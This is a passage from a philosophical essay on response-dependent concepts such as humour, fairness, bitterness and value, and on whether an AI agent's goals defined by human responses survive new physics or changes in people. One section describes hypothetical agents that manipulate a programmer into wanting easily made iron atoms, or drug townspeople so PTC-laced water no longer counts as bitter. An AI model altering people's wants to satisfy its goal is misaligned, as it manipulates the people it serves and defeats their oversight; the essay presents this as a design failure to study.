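Standards are facts about people, as laughter is, so a new theory of matter leaves both in place. Merited amusement can then still serve as an anchor, though a less firm one than colour. People can talk one another out of a standard of humour, as generations have done with ethnic jokes, but nobody can talk a person with normal eyes out of seeing tomatoes as red. It also matters that the standards are people's own. Yao, discussing sentimentalist theories, mentions that D'Arms and Jacobson took several of them to share the idea that moral truth has to be "earned". Applied to jokes, this means that nobody can simply assume there are facts about which ones merit a laugh. If there were such facts, and they went beyond everything in r and s, the formula would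 miss them, and an agent could follow every human standard and still be wrong about what is funny.

Watkins and Shelley object to response-dependent accounts of aesthetic value, which they take to say that being beautiful just is being such as to produce a certain response. They think people accept these accounts partly because aesthetic value seems so closely tied to human beings, but they deny that only a response-dependent account can explain this connection. They may be right. A pun depends on people because it needs a language that people speak, but the sentence has its double meaning whether or not anyone laughs. In a short piece, *Is Beauty Subjective*, Shelley suggests that the right question may be how beauty can be both subjective and objective.

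### Fairness in fifteen societies

Fairness fits the pattern of colour worst of the four concepts. It is hard even to say which response belongs in its equation. We might try acceptance, so that a division is fair if and only if the people involved would accept it. Economists have a game that seems designed to test this.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their part, and if not, neither gets anything. University students usually offer half, their average offer is between 40 and 45 per cent, and they reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. A responder who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

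Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, tried the game outside universities. Twelve field researchers played it in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, with 564 pairs of players in all. Each pair played once, neither player knew who the other was, and the stake was worth at least a day's local wages. In their text Henrich and colleagues give average offers from 26 to 58 per cent, and their summary table puts the extremes at 25 and 57. These are some of the figures in that table:

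| Society | Average offer (% of the stake) | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57 | not comparable |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48 | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43 | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38 | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37 | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26 | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25 | 0 of 14 |

The rejection figure for Lamalera is missing because the researcher there showed responders offers he had invented. He also used packets of cigarettes instead of money so that the game wouldn't look like gambling.

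The researchers couldn't use exactly the same procedure everywhere, but this probably doesn't explain the differences. When Henrich used one procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, the average offers were 26, 34 and 48 per cent. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict what individuals offered, but two features of their societies together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between the societies' average offers. One was how much people's livelihood depended on cooperating with others outside the family, and the other combined how much they used markets with the size and complexity of their society. However, the researchers had ranked the societies on these features by their own judgement.

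Some players treated the ultimatum game like a familiar part of life. Lamalera whalers divide each catch carefully among the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, and nearly two-thirds of proposers there offered exactly half. Among the Au and the Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver. Proposers in both societies sometimes offered more than half, and responders often refused these offers.

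These refusals count against the equation. An Au man who turns down 60 per cent of the stake probably does not think the division unfair to him; he may not want the obligation. Acceptance is no better a sign of fairness. More than half of the offers to Quichua responders were 30 per cent or less, and the responders accepted every one. But someone who thinks an offer stingy may still prefer it to nothing.

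The offers are not direct evidence of what proposers think fair either. Suppose a proposer believes that responders will certainly accept 40 per cent and that two out of three will accept 10 per cent. Offering 40 leaves her 60 per cent of the stake. Offering 10 also leaves her 60 per cent on average, because she keeps 90 per cent two times out of three. If she dislikes risk, she will offer 40 however selfish she is. In several societies, Henrich and colleagues found that the average offer was slightly above the highest offer that a very pessimistic proposer would expect anybody to refuse.

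The *dictator game* removes this motive, because the responder has to take whatever the proposer gives. Gifts averaged 31 per cent of the stake among the Orma of Kenya, 20 per cent among the Hadza and 32 per cent among the Tsimane. Each average was lower than the same society's average offer in the ultimatum game, which was 44 per cent for the Orma. So fear of refusal may explain part of the offers, but people still gave money away when the responder could not refuse.

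The experiment shows that an agent told to find divisions people will accept would settle on very different ones in different places, even though the physics is the same. It doesn't show that these people have different concepts of fairness, because they may all think that equal claims deserve equal shares and disagree about who has a claim to money that an anthropologist has handed to one of them. A Lamalera whaler may see the money as belonging to everyone, like a catch, while a Machiguenga farmer, who lives from his own family's garden, may see it as his own good luck.

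### A fair division without any responses

Fairness also differs from funniness in that we can sometimes work out a fair result without asking how anyone would react. Suppose two people, A and B, have to divide 100 coins, and they are alike in every respect relevant to their claims. Let a and b be their shares. We need two of the conditions John Nash used in his 1950 theory of bargaining.

- No waste: all the coins go to A or B, so a + b = 100.
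- Symmetry: swapping A and B can't change the result, because nothing relevant distinguishes them.

If a rule gives two claimants the shares (a, b), then it gives (b, a) after they are swapped. But the swapped problem is the same as the original, so the rule must give the same answer. Therefore a = b, and since a + b = 100, each gets 50. The same reasoning gives each of n such claimants 100/n.

The argument assumes that the rule picks exactly one division. A looser rule could permit both 60–40 and 40–60 and still treat A and B alike. Tossing a coin for all 100 would also treat them alike, since each would have the same chance, although one would end up with nothing. So symmetry gives 50 each only with further assumptions, but these don't depend on anyone's feelings, and the result would be the same if neither A nor B cared about it.

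Fairness may survive new physics for this reason. The derivation mentions claimants, claims and shares, and says nothing about what they consist of. Chess is similar. A bishop moves diagonally whether it is made of wood or appears on a screen, and no discovery about wood could change the rule. In the notation used for responses, the value of a state depends on p only through c(p), a description of who has what claim and who gets what:

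V(p) = v(c(p))

A new theory in terms of q then needs a function c′ that identifies the claimants and their shares from q. There is no guarantee that c′ exists, just as there was none for r′. If the new model contained no persons, or no way to count them, 100 couldn't be divided by their number. Because fairness is abstract, it can still apply after discoveries about what persons are made of, but it can't apply if the new model has no persons in it.

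The derivation also doesn't cover claimants who differ. If A worked three hours and B worked one, they are no longer alike, and we could give them 50 each, or 75 and 25 in proportion to their work. If B is also hungrier, a third division might be best. Each of these rules can treat like cases alike, so symmetry doesn't determine which one to use. We have to judge which differences matter, and people judge this differently. Among the Aché, successful hunters go without a share of the meat, which is divided equally among the other households, whereas the Lamalera give the harpooner a share of his own.

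Fairness may still depend partly on human responses. If work matters more than hunger only because people resent the neglect of work more than the neglect of hunger, then responses determine how much weight each consideration gets, but not the core of fairness. An agent could keep that core through any change in physics and still be unable to settle most real disputes until somebody supplied the weights.

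Simon Blackburn would object to defining fairness by people's responses at all. According to *What is Colour?* (Macdonald 2015), he thinks that judgements about colour describe things, whereas moral judgements express the speaker's sentiments. On his view, someone who calls a 70–30 split unfair is not predicting how others would react to it, so she can add without contradiction that nearly everyone would accept it. It is much harder to make sense of "nearly everyone with normal eyes sees it as red in good light, but it isn't red".

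### How people treat disagreement

Philosophers who tie a concept to responses usually claim that the connection is part of what ordinary speakers understand. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by asking people whether two speakers who disagree can both be right, as they can if a judgement depends on each speaker's own responses.

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) first asked 50 Princeton students to rate their agreement with 26 statements and mark each one as true, false or an opinion. The statements concerned facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), ethics (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is wrong), social convention (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong) or taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The experimenter then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about and said that somebody else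 had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that possibly neither of them was. Students counted as fully objective about a statement if they had called it true or false and thought the other person mistaken, and as least objective if they had called it an opinion and thought that neither need be mistaken.

Across three experiments, Goodwin and Darley found that people treated ethical statements as clearly more objective than conventions and tastes, and almost as objective as scientific facts. But the ratings varied a good deal between people and between ethical statements. In their later work, summarised by Beebe, people rated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds, and rated a statement as more objective when they thought that most people agreed with it. The second result suggests that these ratings partly measure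 how much agreement people expect. For example, people agree far more about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday than about Michael Bolton's music.

Other researchers have found that the answers depend on who is asked and how:

- The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which two characters, John and Fred, disagreed about whether an act was wrong. Participants did not overwhelmingly say that one of them had to be mistaken, and those whose personality tests showed more openness to experience were more likely to say that neither had to be.
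- *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports that younger people treated ethical statements as less objective than older people did.
- *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* reports that answers vary with the moral claim, and with whether the people who disagree are similar to each other.
- Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, proposed that people are objectivists about harmful acts that they see as unjust. When they changed the design of earlier experiments, partly by varying whether an alien who disagreed could understand the harmful act, most answers became objectivist. Varying how unjust the act seemed also supported their proposal.

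The last study is the most relevant to fairness. If Sousa and colleagues are right, people don't think an unjust act becomes acceptable because a distant community doesn't object to it. That would be hard to explain if "unfair" meant "likely to be rejected by the people around here".

Beauty gave the opposite result. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful and then imagine meeting somebody who didn't find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said that one of the two must be correct and the other not, while 41 per cent said that both were correct and 52 per cent that neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness here. The 7 per cent were also the least sure of their answers.

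In Europe 4.8 per cent said that only one person could be correct, compared with 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia, but this was the least popular answer in every region. The most popular answer in East Asia was that both were correct, while in South America it was that correctness didn't apply. Training in philosophy made little difference. Even among respondents who had chosen to specialise in it, only 17 per cent said that only one person could be correct. These results are a problem for the long tradition, since Hume and Kant, of treating it as common sense that a judgement of beauty can be right or wrong.

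The result is also awkward for both equations at the start of this section, if what people say about beauty also holds for funniness. If "beautiful" worked like "red", with one set of normal observers for everybody, one person would be right in most disagreements, but only 7 per cent thought so. The same problem arises if beautiful things are those that merit a certain pleasure. The 41 per cent who said both people were correct seem to have in mind an equation based on each speaker's own responses. The largest group denied that there was anything to be correct about, which fits Blackburn's view of moral judgement better than any equation.

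Cova and colleagues asked about beauty, not jokes, and they asked what people believe about taste, which may differ from how people behave. Someone who agrees that there is no accounting for taste may still spend the walk home explaining to a companion why a film was bad. If we inferred her concept from her survey answer, a goal based on it would score the film by how much she and her companion enjoyed it and ignore everything they said about it.

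## Whose responses count, and what if they change?

Phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) is a chemical that tastes intensely bitter to some people and has no taste to others. The chemist Arthur Fox discovered this by accident around 1930, when some of the powder got into the air in his laboratory and a colleague complained of a bitter taste that Fox couldn't detect. About 70 to 75 per cent of people worldwide can taste PTC, though the share varies between populations. In 2003 Un-kyung Kim, Dennis Drayna and colleagues traced most of the difference to a single gene, TAS2R38, which codes for one of the tongue's bitter receptors.

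The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used PTC in the 1960s to discuss Locke's secondary qualities. The example is awkward for the reply to Tegmark, which supposes that physics changes while people's responses stay the same, because with PTC the people could change while the chemistry stayed the same.

Suppose 70 of every 100 people can taste PTC. In a simplified genetic model, the other 30 inherited the non-taster version of the gene from both parents. If q is the proportion of all copies of the gene that are this version, the share of non-tasters is q × q, so q is now about 0.55. If q drifted up to 0.95 over many generations, only about 10 people in 100 could taste PTC, and this could happen without anyone ever noticing a change in how anything tasted.

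Whether PTC would still be bitter depends on how we read the basic equation:

x is bitter if and only if x would taste bitter to most people in normal conditions.

On the flexible reading, "most people" means most of the people alive at the time in question. On the rigid reading, it means most people as they actually are now, whatever time we are talking about. Philosophers usually express the rigid reading by adding "actual" to the equation. Another option is to drop the reference to a majority and say only that PTC is bitter for some people and not for others.

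| Reading | 70 of 100 taste PTC | 10 of 100 taste PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Bitter | Not bitter |
| Rigid | Bitter | Bitter, but 90 people can't taste it |
| Relative to a group | Bitter for 70, not for 30 | Bitter for 10, not for 90 |

The formula for a goal needs a small addition to show the difference. Let r(G, p) be the responses that a group of people G have, or would have, to a state of the world p. If G₀ is the people of today and G(p) is whoever lives in state p, the two readings are:

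Rigid: V(p) = v(r(G₀, p))
Flexible: V(p) = v(r(G(p), p))

Under the flexible formula, an agent can change the value of a state by changing either what people respond to or the people themselves.

### Bitterness and cruelty

The flexible reading seems reasonable for bitterness, since cooks would have little reason to avoid PTC if hardly anyone could taste it. The reading seems much worse for cruelty. Simon Blackburn imagined everyone coming to think it permissible to mistreat animals, and said this would show only that everyone had got worse. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* makes the same point about slavery, which would still be immoral if everyone came to accept it.

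Suppose a change in the atmosphere altered people's characters so that they approved of torture for fun. If an action is wrong only if people living at the time would disapprove of it, torture for fun would then be permissible. Vallentyne (1995) calls this the problem of depraved reactions in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*. The rigid reading avoids this result because our own disapproval is what counts, and we disapprove of torture for fun wherever and whenever it happens.

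The rigid reading also has odd results. Yates describes a case that Peter Railton used against it. In an imagined future, people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed and Ethan, clones who grew up apart, share a taxi with a man called Bill. Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. People today may feel that he ought to talk to Ethan, and on the rigid reading that feeling determines what he ought to do, since people of the future have merely lost sight of the value of kinship. Railton thought that talking to Bill would be better for Ed. He concluded that "good", like "bitter", applies relative to a population.

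Railton's case is persuasive partly because nobody in the taxi suffers. His view also implies that cruelty to animals is good for any population whose normal members approve of it, regardless of how the animals respond.

### Lewis on what we would value

David Lewis applied the basic equation to value in general. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) holds that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to be wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal when people imagine as fully and vividly as possible what the thing would be like.

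Lewis counted the theory as subjective because it analyses value in terms of people's attitudes. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, since they may not have imagined it properly. But the theory seems to imply that different things would have been values if people had been disposed differently. Lewis denied that it quite implies this, but added that "it comes too close for comfort".

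Lewis could block the implication by reading "we" rigidly, as people with the dispositions they actually have. Cruelty would then have had no value even if people had been disposed to value it, because only their actual dispositions count. Lewis thought this made the worry harder to state but did not remove it. People with the other dispositions would have applied the same definition to themselves, so their word "value" would have covered cruelty.

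### Does the rigid reading make value objective?

Vallentyne argues that the rigid reading turns a response-dependent account into a form of objectivism, though its defenders don't realise this. Suppose today's people, in suitable conditions, disapprove of exactly those actions that fail to maximise happiness. On the rigid reading, their disapproval settles which actions are wrong in every possible situation, even those where everybody disapproves of something else. An action is therefore always wrong if and only if it fails to maximise happiness. Vallentyne takes two attributes that go together in every possible situation to be the same attribute. On this view, wrongness is the failure to maximise happiness, and people's disapproval only helps us to pick it out.

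He compares this with water. People identify water as the clear liquid that they drink and that flows in rivers, but water is H₂O and would still be H₂O on a planet where nobody drank it.

People probably disapprove of several things, such as deception, broken agreements and the infliction of pain. In that case, Vallentyne identifies wrongness with having at least one of these features. This looks less like a discovery about morality, because people's disapproval may be all that the items on the list have in common. He accepts that such a list may not be a natural category but says his argument doesn't need it to be.

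The step from "always go together" to "are the same" is easier to resist. Vallentyne grants that it fails on some conceptions of attributes, and stipulates one on which it holds. But Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set containing only Socrates suggests that things can necessarily go together without one being part of what the other is. A defender of response-dependence could say that wrongness consists in provoking disapproval in people like us, and that failing to maximise happiness only provokes that disapproval. Rigidifying makes wrongness independent of later people's attitudes, which is one thing people want from objectivity, but it doesn't show that our attitudes play no part in wrongness.

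How an agent stores the definition can affect whether its goal survives a change in physics. PTC and several related compounds that non-tasters can't taste contain the same small group of atoms, nitrogen and carbon bonded to sulphur. An agent convinced by Vallentyne might replace "tastes bitter to today's people" with a list of such chemical features. A new theory of matter could then leave its goal undefined, as quantum mechanics did to the goal of de Blanc's thermostat. If the agent kept the original definition, it could work out a new list under each new theory.

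### One-place and two-place words

Yudkowsky (2008) reaches a similar position in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, using the idea of a function in a computer program. He discusses old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred, the artist, assumes that the monster must find her attractive because she is attractive. Fred treats attractiveness as a function with one input, the woman, when it needs two, an admirer and the thing admired.

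But programmers can also turn a two-place function into a one-place function by supplying one of its inputs in advance. The function plus(a, b) takes two numbers, but setting a to 2 leaves a function that adds 2 to its input. In the same way, supplying Fred as the admirer leaves a fixed function that scores women by their looks and makes no mention of Fred. Yudkowsky calls it Sexiness_20934. The woman scores 5 on this function and 0.01 on the monster's, and Fred and the monster can agree about both numbers.

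Bitterness works the same way. If we supply today's people to the two-place function Bitter(people, substance), we get a one-place function on which PTC scores high, however people later change. The rigid reading uses this one-place function, while the flexible reading keeps the two-place function and supplies new people each time.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to morality in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a post from the same year. The post treats "right" as the name of a fixed question, which includes how to save one's people from harm, how everyone can have more fun and what the funniest jokes are. The question isn't "What do I want?", though people may not be able to state all of it.

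The philosopher Toby Ord asked in a comment on the post where a person's question comes from. If someone's preferences change, either she meant different things by "should" before and after, or she was mistaken at one of those times, and Yudkowsky has to say which. Another commenter, Allan Crossman, thought the view was close to moral relativism. Whether an action is good according to one person's question is a matter of fact, but there is no standard outside the questions for calling one of them better.

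The philosopher Sean Holland had made a related objection to the rigid reading. In a simplified version of his story, people on Earth approve of actions only if they are done out of duty, while people on Twin Earth approve of actions only if they have good consequences. If each community ties "good" to its own actual responses, the word has two meanings, so an Earthling who says an action is good and a Twin-Earthling who says it isn't can both be right. But they seem to disagree about the same thing, just as philosophers on Earth do when they argue about duty and consequences. Vallentyne notes that what "wrong" refers to would then depend on the speaker, as it does with "I" or "here".

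Yates thinks Mark LeBar has a promising reply. If the other community's judgements differ from ours for no good reason, we needn't worry about the difference. If there is a good reason, such as a difference in temperament, it would be chauvinistic to insist that our responses settle what is good for that community.

LeBar's reply helps philosophers more than it helps designers of agents. An agent that acts on both planets still has to choose what to do when the two communities want incompatible things. Holland's scenario could also arise on Earth, since offers in the ultimatum game differed widely between human societies. A fixed function gives the agent a well-defined goal but doesn't determine whose function to use.

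### What each reading would lead an agent to do

*Morality as Fixed Computation* also shows what goes wrong with a flexible goal. A programmer tells an AI, "Do what I want," and the AI ends up with these utilities:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

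The programmer at first wants X, which is hard to obtain. The AI can score 20 by supplying X, or 60 by making him strongly want Y and then producing it. Y might be something stable and easy to make, such as iron atoms. The AI therefore chooses the second plan, even though nobody wanted Y when it began.

Yudkowsky thought no patch would work. Even if the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it has a reason to make him want something it can certainly supply. A rule against altering him would also forbid talking to him, because talking to people changes them. If the programmer forbids only particular kinds of alteration, the AI has a reason to look for others. A similar worry applies to systems trained on people's approval.

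Yudkowsky compared the AI to a strange calculator. An ordinary calculator given 2 + 3 computes the sum, but the strange one computes what it will itself display, so any number it displays is correct. An AI that can choose what people want can likewise make any answer about their wants correct.

The majority rule for bitterness makes the cheating even easier. Suppose an agent has to make sure a town's water isn't bitter, and the water contains PTC. It could filter the water, or it could drug people so that they lose the receptor. If 70 of every 100 people can taste PTC, it needs to drug only 20 of them, because the remaining 50 are not a majority. On the flexible reading the water is then no longer bitter, although half the town still grimaces when drinking it.

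One commenter suggested that the AI should hold the programmer's desires fixed and vary only the supply of what he wants. This rigid reading removes the motive for altering anybody. In the town, it would make the agent filter the water even if 20 people in 100 had lost the receptor. But the agent would also keep filtering, whatever the expense, for centuries after the last taster had died, when it would benefit nobody.

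Wasting filters does little harm, but the same inflexibility could be disastrous in ethics. Another commenter, Tom McCabe, asked whether an AI should set its values once, from the people alive when it starts, or keep updating them as people change. If something reprogrammed everyone to like murder, an AI that kept updating would start helping with the murders. Someone replied that he would want the AI to change people back and wouldn't take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. McCabe asked whether a person from 1800 should have dismissed modern arguments against slavery in the same way. An AI that fixed its values in 1800, from people who accepted slavery, might have defended slavery ever since.

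The rigid reading protects the belief that slavery is wrong, but only if someone fixes the standard after people have come to hold that belief. Nobody can be sure which of today's attitudes will look as bad in two hundred years as accepting slavery does now.

### Would better responders help?

Both problems might disappear if what counts is how people would respond in better conditions. The philosophers David Enoch and David Sobel have argued over whether a response-dependent account can justify counting those responses. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, part of their exchange, begins from the fact that philosophers who base moral facts on responses usually privilege some actual responses over others. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a version in which what matters is what people would want if they knew more, had more time to consider moral arguments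 and understood themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a family, for example, might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

Even if the responses that count are those that future people would have if well informed, an agent can produce people who would still want iron after learning everything there is to know. Vallentyne points out that as long as the result depends partly on the responders' actual dispositions, changing those dispositions changes the result. To remove the motive to alter people, a designer has to start from people as they are now and ask what they would want with more knowledge and reflection.

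Better information would correct some present mistakes. Many defenders of slavery in 1800 had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and learning the facts would have removed those beliefs. But information alone would not change a slaveholder who knew the facts and didn't care. Traditional ideal-observer theories address this by making the observers perfectly benevolent as well as fully rational. The theorist then has to say whom the observers care about and how much, and the answers already contain much of the morality that the responses were meant to provide.

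Michael Smith (1989) took this approach furthest. He proposed that an action is right if a person would want to do it after reasoning by principles that correspond to valid moral principles. His example of such a principle is that, other things being equal, it is desirable to relieve someone's pain if you can. On this account, an agent needs to know which principles are valid before it can identify the right responders, so it might as well follow the principles directly. Smith admitted that if no such principles are valid, all claims that an action is right are strictly false. In that case, he was prepared to consider a relativistic theory.

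Knowledge and time for reflection don't have this defect, since we can describe them without saying which responses are correct. But we still need a reason to give more weight to the responses people would have under these conditions. If responses tracked independent facts, the reason would be that better conditions make them more accurate. Enoch objects that someone who thinks responses settle the facts can't give this reason. A defender can say instead that people already defer to what they would think if they knew more, but then the authority of ideal conditions comes from people's present standards. Vallentyne adds that idealised people may be so unlike us that it isn't clear why their responses should guide our judgements.

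The improved responders may also disagree. In Vallentyne's simple scheme, an action is wrong if all the relevant people would disapprove of it and permissible if all would approve. If 60 of 100 well-informed people disapprove and 40 approve, it is neither. He thinks that morality can tolerate a few such cases but that an account with too many is implausible. An agent would need a separate rule for deciding what to do in those cases. Some responses would also not change with reflection. A non-taster who learned all of chemistry and reflected on it at length would still taste nothing in PTC.

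Yudkowsky answers the worry about fixed mistakes by arguing that the starting point includes ways of changing one's mind. Arguments can change people's deepest values, and even what they count as a moral argument. A designer could build on this by letting an agent change people's responses only in ways that those people's present standards allow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether anyone would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Probably most people would accept the pill, but few would agree to a treatment that made them long for iron atoms.

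This proposal needs a way to tell persuasion from manipulation, which is hard when every conversation changes the listener a little. It also lets present people veto their own improvement. For example, a slaveholder in 1800 might have refused to hear the arguments that later convinced his grandchildren.

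## What can new physics still unsettle?

Once a designer has decided whose responses count, an agent that aims to reduce the pain in the world still has to add the responses up. If the painful experiences in the world have scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is:

T = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The value of each experience depends on how somebody responds to it. The total value also depends on how many experiences there are, and some goals depend on when those experiences happen. A toothache hurts whatever physicists discover, but a discovery could change our answer to whether one world contains more pain than another, or show that the question has no answer.

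### One patient, two branches

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state, which can be a sum of several components, each with a number called its amplitude. When somebody measures the system, the Born rule gives each outcome a probability equal to the square of the size of its amplitude. In the usual textbook account, one outcome happens and the other components disappear. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that no component disappears and every outcome happens, each in its own *branch* of the world, with its own version of the people who made the measurement.

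Suppose a patient with a toothache and a pain score of 10 sits next to a device that measures a particle. The two possible outcomes have squared amplitudes, or *weights*, of 0.9 and 0.1. After the measurement, there is a patient with a toothache in each branch. If we count branches, the total pain is 10 + 10 = 20. If we weight them, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, the same as before. Neither patient notices any change, but an agent trying to reduce total pain would have a reason to keep such devices away from people in pain if it counted branches.

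The choice of rule also affects medical decisions. Two machines might each use a quantum measurement to decide whether a patient gets a painkiller. Machine A gives it in a branch of weight 0.9, and machine B in a branch of weight 0.1. Each machine leaves the patient in pain in one branch, so an agent that counts branches is indifferent between them. An agent that weights branches gets a total pain of 1 for machine A and 9 for machine B, so it chooses A, as would anyone who believes in a single world.

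In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) uses "Egalitarianism" for the view that a person should care equally about each of her future selves. The view has some appeal, since every branch is equally real. Greaves rejects it because it requires a definite number of branches, and there isn't one.

### Why nobody can count the branches

Physicists explain branching by *decoherence*. When a system interacts with its surroundings, such as air molecules and light, the components of its quantum state very quickly stop interfering with one another, and each then develops as if the others weren't there. Saunders (2022) points out in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* that even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang is enough to cause this in a speck of dust. Branching therefore happens everywhere, and a single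 experiment produces huge numbers of branches for each outcome.

Greaves gives three reasons why these branches have no exact number:

- Decoherence only approximately determines how to divide the state into components. A slightly different division can change the number of branches enormously while hardly affecting their total weight.
- Somebody has to decide how finely to distinguish branches. Very fine divisions produce branches that still interfere, and very coarse ones lump together visibly different situations, but nothing selects one exact level in between.
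- Branching is usually continuous. Many of the interactions that cause it depend on position, which doesn't come in separate steps.

When people call the branches "countless", according to *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), the word should mean that their number is undefined.

Saunders adds that a simple count would ignore the quantum state even if the number were definite. If the weight of an outcome shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to one in a million, the count stays the same. It drops to zero only when the weight is exactly zero, which a laboratory can't achieve for measurements like this.

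Saunders proposes a different count, modelled on Ludwig Boltzmann's count of the microscopic states of a gas. He divides the state into branches of equal amplitude. In the patient's case, if each branch has a weight of 0.001, 900 branches have the first outcome and 100 have the second. If each has a weight of 0.0001, the numbers are 9,000 and 1,000. The size of the branches is arbitrary, but the ratio is always 9 to 1, which agrees with the Born rule. By this count, the measurement doesn't double the patient's pain, because the weights always add up to 1 and so the total number of branches stays the same.

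### Restoring ordinary choices

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed an argument by the physicist David Deutsch that any rational agent in Everett's universe must use the weights. Wallace assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences stay consistent over time and depend only on the physical states its acts produce, and that the agent doesn't care about branching as such if nobody's reward changes.

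Suppose game C pays a reward on an outcome of weight 2/3. Game D has three outcomes of weight 1/3 each and pays the same reward on two of them. After winning game C, the agent could split the winning branch into two branches of weight 1/3. It doesn't care about the extra branching, so C is worth as much to it with the split as without. Once the agent erases the records of the individual outcomes, C with the split leaves the world in the same physical state as D. The agent must therefore value C and D equally, although a person who counted outcomes would prefer D.

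Wallace extends this reasoning to show that the agent must rank its options by their utilities, weighted by squared amplitude. The agent then makes the same choices as someone who believes in a single world and treats the weights as probabilities.

The assumption that rational agents don't care about branching is open to dispute. An agent who thinks two patients in pain are worse than one cares about branching for that reason. Wallace replies that nobody could act on this preference, because branching never stops and there is no definite number of branches to minimise. Mandolesi's *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) criticises the proof's axioms and concludes that it doesn't show that rational agents would use the Born rule. Greaves doubted a related assumption in an earlier version of the proof, and thought that people in Everett's universe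 should accept, as a basic principle, that the branch weights determine how much to care for each future self.

A rational agent could also have preferences about the branching world as a whole, and according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) these need not amount to maximising a weighted sum. *One world versus many* (2009) argues that it is consistent to count future selves by the experiments they remember. Everett's supporters may object that nobody can count all the states of mind that a person's future selves might have, but that vagueness would come from their theory of mind, not from the branches. If so, an agent trying to count pains would need a better account of what makes two experiences distinct, which physics alone might not provide.

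### One pain in two brains

The same question arises without quantum mechanics. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. On Duplication, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add another severe pain. On Unification it would add none, so pain would be no reason against making the copy.

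Bostrom argues for Duplication partly from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. On Unification, identical brain states share a single experience, so every possible pain would occur anyway and nobody could cause or prevent one. He thinks we should reject a view with that consequence. Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, far more observers will measure 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, mistaken readings are as common as correct ones, and we learn little from a reading of 2.7.

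The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found came from Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece. Zuboff thought that a person who began as one of the brains must have been both all along. Bostrom answers that there is an experience on each side of the operating table throughout, whatever happens to the person.

Duplicating a mind still doesn't always give a whole number of experiences. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind and has its wires split lengthwise to make two computers. If an insulating sheet separates the halves, each can go on computing even when the other fails, so he says the duplication happens when the sheet goes in. But the sheet could separate only some of the components, or be thin enough for signals to sometimes leak through. He concludes that some such systems have a fractional number of identical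 experiences. A total could include a fraction, but an agent would need a theory of computation to work out which fraction.

### Adding to an infinite total

If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, its total pleasure is infinite. Giving someone 5 more units of pleasure doesn't change the total, since ∞ + 5 = ∞. If the universe also contains infinite pain, the total is undefined. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, explains that current physics makes such a universe likely, and that theories that rank outcomes by total value would then seem unable to rank any outcome above another. Nick Bostrom has made a similar argument.

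One repair, called *expansionism*, compares worlds A and B over larger and larger regions. From a starting point p in space and time, we add up the differences in value (A minus B) within a distance r of p, and let r grow. A is better than B if, for every starting point, the sum eventually becomes positive and stays positive.

Suppose A and B are identical except that A contains an extra pleasure of 5 at a distance of 3 from p. The sum is 0 until r reaches 3, and 5 from then on. From any other starting point, the sum also rises from 0 to 5, at some other distance, so A is better. The rule can also compare worlds that differ infinitely. It ranks a world where happy people live at every place and in every period above one where they live in a single period, though both totals are infinite.

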